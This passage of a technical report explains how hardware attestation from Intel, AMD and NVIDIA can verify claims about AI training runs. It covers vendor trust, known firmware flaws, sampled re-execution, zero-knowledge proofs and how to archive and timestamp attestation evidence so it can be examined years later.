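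AMD used CMAC, a message authentication code, instead of a hash function. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, quotes Google's explanation that someone who knows the CMAC key can follow the calculation and add data that brings the result back to the value AMD signed. The toy boot measurements allowed the same trick, when a false loader reported 41 to restore the expected register value.

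AMD processors from the Zen 1 generation to at least Zen 4 all used the same key to check microcode patches, so a leak from one chip would have exposed them all. The key was already public, because AMD had used an example key from a published standard.

Google made unauthorised microcode patches for Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin in April 2025 and scheduled the fix for Zen 5 servers for the same month. The attacker needs administrator privileges on the host, outside the VM. A confidential VM is supposed to be safe from anyone with those privileges, and a prover who owns the server already has them.

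Google's test patch made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, but it also marked the number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it. A patch that left out the invalid marking could make keys generated in the VM predictable, and the prover could then sign a checkpoint record for any file. The launch measurement would still be correct and the attestation report genuine, because AMD's separate security processor produces both.

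### How a verifier can recognise a repaired machine

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the security processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load a tampered patch. Operators install both changes by updating the BIOS and restarting.

A verifier can confirm the fix from the SEV-SNP report, which includes version numbers for the trusted computing base (TCB). AMD gives a minimum SNP firmware version of 24 for EPYC Milan and 23 for the newer Genoa. The two oldest EPYC generations predate SEV-SNP, so they have no such report.

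Old firmware could lie about a version number, so AMD makes the signing key depend on it. Simplified to one component, the method works like this:

1. The chip starts with a secret root seed at level 255.
2. It hashes the seed once for each level down to the version of the installed firmware. Version 24 receives the result of 231 hashes, and version 23 the result of 232.
3. The firmware's signing key comes from that result.

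A machine running version 24 can compute version 23's value by hashing its own value once more, but a machine running version 23 cannot reverse the hash, so a vulnerable machine cannot sign as a repaired one. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) shows that each key's certificate states the versions, including one for microcode.

The minimum version rises as new flaws are found, so a verifier has to keep following AMD's bulletins. Some repairs do not change the version. For one flaw in the security processor, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) notes that the Milan update left the boot loader's version unchanged, and it identifies the repair by a separate platform-information bit.

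On Milan, the versioned key no longer proves that a flaw has been repaired. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports extracting the root seed, and anyone who has the seed can compute the key for every version. AMD had blocked reads of the fuses that hold the seed, but not writes to them. The paper's proposed fixes involve the chip's permanent boot code and its fuse hardware, which AMD cannot replace in processors it has already sold. A verifier should therefore not accept Milan reports from a prover who controls the server.

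### What the verifier leaves to the vendor

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each do seven jobs that a verifier relies on:

| Job | Can outsiders check it? | What a failure permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Only by testing finished chips | Altered computation or false reports on every chip with the fault |
| Key generation and storage | No | Forged reports from any chip whose key leaks |
| Firmware signing | They can check the signature, but seldom the code | Genuine reports from a machine running hostile firmware |
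| Certificate issue | They can check the chain, but not that the key is inside a chip | Valid reports from a chip that does not exist |
| Reference values | Only if they can rebuild the firmware | Altered firmware that matches its expected value |
| Revocation | They can read the list, but not see what is missing | Stolen keys and vulnerable machines that still pass |
| Disclosure | Only by finding the flaw themselves | Trust in machines that the vendor knows to be vulnerable |

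CVE-2024-56161 was a chip design fault that defeated firmware signing. *Fabricked*, the attack that forges SEV-SNP reports through motherboard firmware, exploited a different design decision. According to *Fabricked* (2026), AMD gives motherboard makers almost unrestricted control over certain registers that route data inside the processor and relies on the security processor to check the result.

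Keys are the hardest part to examine, because they may also exist outside the chip. Morphisms' *Key Derivation* says that Intel generates a root key for each processor at an offline facility, fuses it into the chip and keeps a copy in a database. enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI* says that an AMD service holds the seeds for the signing keys that cloud providers can use. AMD probably also holds secrets for its ordinary chip keys. Its specification says that customers can request certificates for firmware versions AMD has not yet released, and AMD would presumably need a way to compute those public keys in order to certify them. A thief with access to such databases could forge attestation reports without touching a server.

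Outsiders see little of the firmware either. Red Hat distributes vendors' binary files to customers but has "very limited to no visibility and control" over them, according to its *CVE-2024-56161*. AMD offers microcode and firmware under a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability*, which would limit what a reviewer could publish.

Revocation can lag behind disclosure. Unmitigated Risk, a security practitioner's blog, records that in 2022 vulnerable SGX machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers had published the flaws.

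Disclosure of AMD's flaw took 131 days. AMD gave its customers a fix in December 2024, but Google delayed publication until February to coordinate with AMD. Google held back the full details until March because the fix had to pass through a long supply chain. Before February, a verifier had little reason to reject an unpatched machine. AMD said it had received no reports of the attack on any system, according to MiTAC's *Security Center* (2025). That would reassure a cloud customer more than a verifier, since a prover that attacked its own server would not report it.

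### A vendor under orders, or with a stake in the result

A government could order a chipmaker to sign special firmware, hand over a stored key, or certify a key that was never in a chip. The resulting evidence would pass every check, and a secrecy order could stop the company from warning anyone. The government could also have the chipmaker revoke a foreign developer's certificates, so that truthful records from that developer would fail verification.

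These risks are remote for a hospital that buys a fine-tuned model but central to an agreement between rival states, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) calls proprietary chips from a handful of vendors a liability for international verification.

A vendor may also have its own interest in the result. Large AI developers are valuable customers, and revoking the keys of a customer's servers could interrupt a training run that cost millions of dollars. A vendor could help such a customer by being slow to revoke a key or announce a flaw, without forging anything. Coordination was a plausible reason for the delay in publishing CVE-2024-56161, but an outsider would struggle to tell a justified delay from one that suited a customer.

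### Published source, independent verifiers and a second vendor

Publishing firmware source code helps people find mistakes. AMD released part of its security processor's code in 2023, and a researcher then found several flaws in it, including typing errors and missing checks on input. But reading that code would not necessarily have revealed CVE-2024-56161, because the faulty check was in the processor's read-only memory. Source code is also of limited use unless outsiders can rebuild the exact binary, as CENSUS did with Intel's quoting enclave.

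A public log of every firmware version the vendor signs would address a different danger, that the vendor might sign a special version for one customer. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple keeps a similar log of every production build for its Private Cloud Compute service, and users' devices refuse to communicate with a server whose measurements are not in it. A firmware log would not expose a vendor that used a stored key to sign false reports directly.

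An independent verifier prevents the vendor or the cloud provider from misreporting the result of a check. The vendor keeps all its other roles, as it does with local verification of an NVIDIA GPU.

An Intel quote and an NVIDIA report describe different parts of the machine, so having both does not protect against either vendor failing. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being false, independently of the other. A record that needs both has about a 2 percent chance of containing a false report. If two complete records of the same training had to agree, one on each vendor's hardware, the chance that both were false would be 0.01 percent.

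Duplicating the whole run on another vendor's hardware would double its cost, and the two vendors' failures may not be independent. The TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD, and one government could give orders to both companies. Repeating only some of the steps on the second vendor's hardware would cost less.

### Repeating a sample of training steps

A verifier can repeat part of a run from a saved checkpoint, as in the example of the pirated books. To check a single step, it needs the state saved just before that step. The prover must commit to the whole record before learning which steps the verifier will check.

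The size of the sample depends on how many steps the prover might have falsified. In a run of 10,000 steps:

| Falsified steps | Steps to repeat for a 99 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 44 |
| 100 | About 450 |
| 10 | About 3,700 |

Sampling therefore usually catches a run that used the wrong dataset throughout, but it can easily miss a few altered steps. Whether those steps matter depends on how much one step can change the model. If the program accepted any update, a single step could replace all the weights.

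Computers that run the same training correctly can also get slightly different results, because different hardware adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. If a verifier tolerates small differences, a prover can hide small changes. Storage is another obstacle, since one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up 810 GB, and saving a copy at each of 10,000 steps would take 8.1 petabytes. A prover can save fewer copies, but the verifier then has to repeat all the steps since the last saved copy.

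If the verifier uses its own computers, this check does not depend on the prover's hardware vendor. But the developer may refuse to hand over its weights and data. In that case, it could send the sampled steps to a confidential VM on a server that uses a different vendor's hardware and is guarded by an unrelated company.

### Checking ordinary GPUs from a CPU TEE

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026) builds sampling into a training run that uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. The program restricts the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total.

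An ordinary GPU calculates the gradients, limits their size and adds them up. The CPU TEE keeps the weights and optimizer state, generates the noise, updates the model and repeats a random selection of the GPU's calculations. The verifier doesn't need a report from the GPU, so it doesn't rely on NVIDIA's keys, certificates or reference values, but Intel or AMD still has to vouch for the TEE.

In the experiments with language models, this took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer than the same private training on GPUs without checks. Training entirely inside the CPU TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The percentages may not apply to ordinary training, because private training already does extra work for each example.

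The design is meant to catch frequent cheating. The researchers set the threshold at 50 falsified steps, or 0.33 to 0.89 percent of the steps in their language-model tests. Below that number, the three attacks they tried improved the model little or not at all, though they explicitly do not claim that every attack would fail. All three attacks tried to make the model more accurate, but a prover might instead want to insert a backdoor. Ordinary training may also lack the limit on gradients that restricts the damage here.

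### Zero-knowledge proofs for a frontier run

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that a training step was computed correctly without revealing the model's weights or the training data. Existing systems are too slow for a large run. One takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of lightweight fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only a sample of steps:

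1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. A device on the network separately hashes the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks a step at random.
4. The developer repeats that step on its GPUs and proves that the results follow the committed procedure and match the earlier hashes.

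The GPUs must give exactly the same answer when they repeat a step, which normally slows them down. The proposal combines reported results with projections:

| Item | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeatability, 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s | 1.6 to 8.2% slower | Reported result |
| Hashing intermediate results, current method | 1.6 to 3.3% slower | Reported result |
| Hashing with better software | 0.5 to 1.5% slower | Projection |
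| Total for a 405-billion-parameter model | About 2 to 10% of training cost | Projection |
| Working proof of concept | About 36 months away | Projection |

The projected total applies the repeatability result for the small model to one more than 50 times as large, which would train on thousands of GPUs. It also assumes the model is divided in a way that avoids losing bandwidth between GPUs. With tensor parallelism, current settings for exact repeatability lose 64 to 89 percent of that bandwidth, and the software to fix this does not exist yet. The total does not include generating the proofs.

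The proposal covers only the initial training of dense models. Mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres are among its 13 open problems. Sampling has the same weakness with the proofs as without them, because a proof for one step does not verify the steps the auditor did not choose.

Even the finished system would need some trusted hardware. Without the network device, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a run that never happened. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the device and must protect it inside the developer's data centre. The weaker version uses a network card with signed firmware, so the verifier would have to trust the card's manufacturer.

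## Checking an archived training attestation years later

The checks described so far take place while the vendors' services can still respond to queries about the hardware. But a dispute over a model may begin years after training, when the vendors have replaced the files those checks use and the developer has scrapped the server.

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a model in January 2026 on a server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor and one H100. A TDX quote certified a signing key made inside the VM, the GPU produced its own report, and the VM signed a record of the final checkpoint. In 2031, a publisher claims the developer trained the model on pirated books, and a court asks an examiner how far to rely on the record.

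### What the examiner needs

The examiner has to repeat the appraisal twice, first as a verifier would have done it in January 2026 and then with everything learned since. Both appraisals need collateral (the certificates, revocation lists and status files that the vendors publish), much of which is temporary.

| Item | Stated validity | Can the examiner get it in 2031? |
|---|---|---|
| TDX quote and H100 report | No expiry date | Only from someone who kept them |
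| Intel's root certificate | Until 31 December 2049 | Probably |
| Intel's intermediate certificate | About 15 years | Probably |
| Certificate for the processor's device key | About 7 years | Perhaps not, because Intel can refuse requests for old firmware levels |
| Intel's TCB status file and quoting-enclave file | 30 days in Intel's samples | No, Intel withdraws old versions |
| Certificate for the key that signs those files | About 7 years | Only if someone saved it with the files |
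| Intel's revocation lists | Until the update date in each list | Only the current list |
| GPU's certificates | Until the year 9999 in Intel's sample | Only if someone saved them |
| RIMs for the GPU's driver and VBIOS | Certificates expire in late 2027 in the sample | Unsafe to assume |
| NVIDIA's answers on revocation | Status at the time of the request | Only the status in 2031 |
| Verifier's token | Five minutes in the sample | Only from someone who kept it |
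| Public key that checks the token | Until the verifier replaces it | Unsafe to assume |
| VM image, source code and training record | No expiry date | Only from the developer or an archive |

The lifetimes of Intel's certificates come from Intel's (2020) specification for its attestation keys. The GPU dates come from Intel's sample token for Blackwell, so an archivist should read the dates in the H100's own certificates. The year 9999 conventionally marks a certificate with no planned expiry.

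The TCB status file is the easiest item to lose. It lists firmware versions for a processor model and the status of each. Intel numbers these files, and its service returns "410 Gone" for a request for one older than the current default. Requests for revocation lists have no date or version option.

### What an expiry date means

When a certificate expires, its issuer no longer promises to publish warnings about the key, but an old signature can still be valid. Ordinary verification software rejects the expired certificate because it checks it against the current date, so the examiner needs software that can check the evidence as of a chosen date in January 2026.

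Checks written for live services can also fail on archived reports simply because time has passed. Phala, for example, tells customers to confirm that a `stale_after` time in its gateway's report is still in the future, so every archived report will eventually fail. Similarly, a token expires after five minutes to stop someone from reusing it to access a service, but the examiner only wants to know whether the verifier signed it.

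Intel's revocation lists follow RFC 5280, an internet standard that lets an issuer remove a revoked certificate from its list some time after the certificate expires. A device certificate issued in 2023, for example, would expire in about 2030. If Intel revoked it in 2028, the 2031 list might not include it. The archive therefore needs the revocation lists published between training and the certificate's expiry.

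### How the same quote becomes out of date

When Intel fixes a flaw in the firmware or software behind attestation, it starts a TCB recovery. It publishes the fix, issues a new status file and marks machines without the fix as out of date.

Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* documents a recovery that began on 10 February 2026, a few weeks after the run in this example. Intel disclosed flaws in the TDX module in advisories INTEL-SA-01397 and INTEL-SA-01314. It classifies them as out-of-bounds reads and an out-of-bounds write, which let a program access memory outside its permitted area. Module version 1.5.24 fixes them on this processor. The previous recovery, in August 2025, required version 1.5.16.

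Suppose the developer's server had every fix from August 2025 and was running 1.5.16. To find its status, a verifier reads the version numbers in the quote and the device certificate. It then goes down the levels in the status file, newest first, and stops at the first level whose numbers the machine meets or exceeds. Simplified to a single number, the result changes like this:

1. The quote gives the TDX module's security version as 5.
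2. Status file 20, from August 2025, lists version 5 as "UpToDate". The quote passes.
3. Status file 21, from February 2026, lists version 6 as "UpToDate" and version 5 as "OutOfDate". The same quote now gets the second result.

The developer can update the server, but the update cannot change a quote that the server has already signed.

The result also depends on which file the verifier requests. Intel offers the newest file on the day of disclosure to anyone who asks for the "early" version. The default version, called "standard", follows 12 months later. For the January quote, the dates in Intel's schedule imply these results:

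| Date of check | With the newest file | With the default file |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | UpToDate | UpToDate |
| March 2026 | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
| January 2027 | OutOfDate | UpToDate |
| March 2027 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

For a year after a flaw is publicly disclosed, a verifier using the default status file still gets "UpToDate" for a machine with that flaw. An archived result is therefore hard to interpret without the number of the status file the verifier used.

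The schedule also sets a deadline for archiving the files. In the forum post *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Scott_R_Intel explains that customers can request by number any file between the default and the newest. File 20 should therefore remain available until file 21 becomes the default on 10 February 2027. After that, anyone who needs file 20 will have to find a saved copy.

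### Good standing then, and known flaws now

The examiner should ask separately whether the machine was in good standing when it signed the quote and whether we now know that it was vulnerable at the time.

The collateral from January 2026 shows that the machine was up to date at the time, which is evidence that the developer maintained it properly. The record may still be unreliable, because the flaws disclosed in February were already in the module in January, and somebody who knew about them could have exploited them.

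An "OutOfDate" status does not show that anyone exploited a flaw. The examiner has to read the advisories to learn what an attacker could have done. A flaw that only exposes memory might leak the VM's signing key, while one that lets an attacker change memory might allow them to alter the weights. If neither was possible, the status is a weak reason to doubt the record.

If nobody saved file 20, a later file may still help answer the first question. Each level has a TCB date, and Intel marks a level "OutOfDate" only if it has published an enforced fix after that date. Intel's service also lists the dates of past recoveries. An examiner who finds a TCB date of August 2025, and no recovery between then and January 2026, can conclude that the machine was current when it signed.

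This fallback depends on Intel still supporting the processor. After a product's servicing lifetime ends, Intel adds the code INTEL-DOC-10001 to its entry at the next recovery. According to Intel, the newest file then gives no positive result for that product. In 2031, a negative status might therefore mean only that the processor is old. Until a fix in late 2025, Intel's verification library could also omit some advisories from its results, although the status and date were correct. An examiner should therefore look up the advisories independently instead of relying on an archived list.

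The original verifier may also have accepted a machine that was already out of date. Intel's *Platform TCB* includes a sample policy that accepts any machine whose TCB date is less than seven months old. The developer's server, with a TCB date in mid-August 2025, would have passed until mid-March 2026, a month after Intel disclosed the new flaws. The allowance is reasonable because cloud providers need time to update thousands of servers, but the examiner has to see the policy to know how out of date an accepted machine could have been.

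Because a machine exposed to a physical attack such as TEE.fail can still be "UpToDate", the examiner has to consult published research as well.

Revocation lists also change after a training run. After TEE.fail, Intel updated its lists in November 2025 so that verifiers would reject quotes from the researchers' demonstration bot, which used a genuine Intel key. Intel warned that the bot's sample verification tool used a saved copy of the old list and would still accept the forgeries. The January 2026 list shows what a verifier could have known at the time, but the examiner needs later lists to check whether Intel has since revoked the key behind the archived quote.

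### Backdated evidence

A quote contains no date from a trusted clock. Suppose the developer kept no attestation in 2026 and invents one in 2030 because it expects a lawsuit:

1. It takes its old server, which still has the firmware of January 2026, and extracts the device key with an interposer.
2. It finds the device certificate that it saved in 2026. A certificate issued in 2030 could give the forgery away through its start date.
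3. It forges a quote and a checkpoint record, as in the earlier example of the pirated books, with the measurements of a VM image that was public in 2026.

The signatures are valid, the versions are right for January 2026, and the saved status file lists the status as "UpToDate". Nothing in the quote shows that the developer made it four years later.

A nonce does not prevent this, because it establishes only the earliest date the attestation could have been made. If a verifier sent the developer a nonce in January 2026, the developer can still use it to make an attestation in 2030.

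A developer can backdate the GPU report without stealing a key. An H100 with its old firmware will sign a 2026 nonce in 2030, and the resulting report will be genuine. A developer could also actually run the approved training in 2030, on old firmware, and claim that it took place in 2026. Only the date would be false, but the date may determine who published first or which law applied.

### Timestamps and log entries

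A trusted timestamp shows the latest date on which the evidence could have been created. The developer sends a hash of the evidence, but not the evidence itself, to a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs the hash together with the current time. Anyone with the evidence can later hash it, compare the result with the signed hash and check the authority's signature.

If the verifier issued its nonce on 5 January 2026 and the authority timestamped the quote on 30 January, the processor must have signed the quote between those dates. A quote forged in 2030 would have a different hash, and the authority would not sign that hash with a 2026 date.

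The timestamp has to cover the GPU report and the checkpoint record as well as the quote. A timestamp on the quote alone shows that the VM's signing key existed in January, but someone who obtained the private key later could still use it to sign a false record.

An entry in a transparency log can also show when an attestation existed. But the log's operator chooses the dates it records, so the entry is strong evidence of its date only if somebody outside the log saved a signed tree root at the time and can show that the entry was already in that tree. A timestamp authority could also lie or lose its key, so a careful developer would use two unrelated authorities, or an authority and a log.

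Neither the timestamp nor the log entry helps if the developer had already stolen the device key in January 2026. The developer could forge the quote on 29 January and have it timestamped on the 30th. Both records would be accurate, because they show when the evidence existed, not how the developer made it.

This is a realistic concern because the TEE.fail researchers had published their attack three months earlier. The key could even have been stolen before the developer owned the server. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key months or years before a second-hand processor goes into service. With a timestamp, the examiner has to ask only whether anyone could have stolen the key by 30 January 2026, rather than by 2031. Answering that requires evidence about who had physical access to the server.

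### Renewing a timestamp

A timestamp is also a signature, so its certificate expires and its algorithm may weaken. To preserve it, the archive obtains a new timestamp covering both the evidence and the old timestamp while the old one is still secure.

For example, suppose the archive renews its January 2026 timestamp in 2029, before the first authority's certificate expires. In 2031, the examiner checks the 2029 timestamp first. It is still valid, so the 2026 timestamp existed in 2029. At that point the older timestamp's algorithm was still secure and its certificate still valid, so nobody could have forged it. The evidence therefore existed in January 2026.

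The archive has to obtain the second timestamp before anyone can forge the first authority's signatures. Otherwise, the second timestamp might only confirm that a forgery existed.

If the hash function is weakening, the archive has to rehash all the original files with a stronger one. A new timestamp over the old hashes would not help, because someone might be able to construct a different file with the same old hash. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard for long-term archives, supports both renewing timestamps and rehashing files.

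Renewing the timestamps can also protect the quote from weaknesses in Intel's cryptography. According to Intel's specification, every certificate in the chain uses a 256-bit elliptic-curve signature. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out the private keys from the public ones, after which anyone could forge a complete chain and a quote that appears to date from 2026. Only the timestamps would then distinguish a genuine quote from a forged one, by showing that it existed before such forgery was possible. The later timestamps would need an algorithm that resists quantum computers.

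### An archive procedure

Much of the collateral is available only around the time of training, so the work has to start then.

1. **Before training**, obtain a nonce from the verifier, and have the verifier keep a dated record of it.
2. **When the VM produces its quote**, save the quote and the original GPU report. A token is no substitute, because an examiner cannot appraise the evidence again from it.
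3. **On the same day**, save the certificate chains, Intel's revocation lists, the default and newest status files, the quoting-enclave files, the RIMs and NVIDIA's signed answers on revocation.
4. **Appraise everything**, and save the result, the policy, the verification software, the token and the public key that checks the token.
5. **After each checkpoint that matters**, save its signed record and timestamp the record's hash.
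6. **At the end of the run**, save the VM image, its source code, the training record and the checkpoint. Keep the dataset too, or record who holds it.
7. **List the hashes of all these files**, timestamp the list with two authorities and enter its hash in a public log. Save the log's proof and signed root.
8. **Give copies to independent parties.** A developer that holds the only copy can lose the inconvenient parts. Encryption can protect private files, but someone has to preserve the key.
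9. **Add new collateral over time.** Save later revocation lists, and after each TCB recovery save the new status file and the advisories. Timestamp these additions.
10. **Renew the timestamps** before a certificate expires or an algorithm weakens.
11. **Test the archive once a year** by repeating the appraisal on a computer with no internet connection. A missing file is much easier to replace after one year than after five.

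The collateral is small, but the VM image, checkpoint and dataset take up most of the storage, and their owners may not want to share them. Independent parties could hold the collateral and the hashes while the developer keeps the large files, but the examiner would then depend on the developer to produce them.

### When part of the archive is missing

Few archives will be complete after five years. This table shows what the examiner can still conclude after each failure, assuming the rest of the archive is sound.

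| Failure | Conclusion that remains |
|---|---|
| The January 2026 status file is missing | The signature and firmware versions are still checkable. A later file's TCB date may show that the machine was current |
| The quote was "UpToDate" in 2026 and is "OutOfDate" now | The machine had the fixes available at the time, but an attacker might have used a flaw disclosed later |
| The RIMs are missing | A genuine GPU signed these measurements. The examiner cannot tell whether NVIDIA recognised the firmware |
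| The key that checks the token is missing | The token is an unsigned note, but the examiner can appraise the original evidence again |
| Only the token and its key survive | The verifier accepted some evidence, and nobody can check whether it was right |
| The VM image and source code are missing | Software with a known measurement ran, but nobody can read what it did |
| The evidence has no timestamp or log entry | The record may be accurate, but the developer could have made it at any time after the verifier issued the nonce |
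| The archive renewed its timestamp too late | The later timestamp shows only that the evidence existed at the renewal date |
| Intel revoked the device key in 2028, and a 2026 timestamp survives | The evidence is older than the revocation. Its value depends on whether the key leaked before the timestamp |
| Intel revoked the device key in 2028, and no timestamp survives | The quote is no longer reliable evidence of the run |
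| Someone had stolen the device key before January 2026 | The developer committed to this account of the training by the timestamp's date, but the account may be false |
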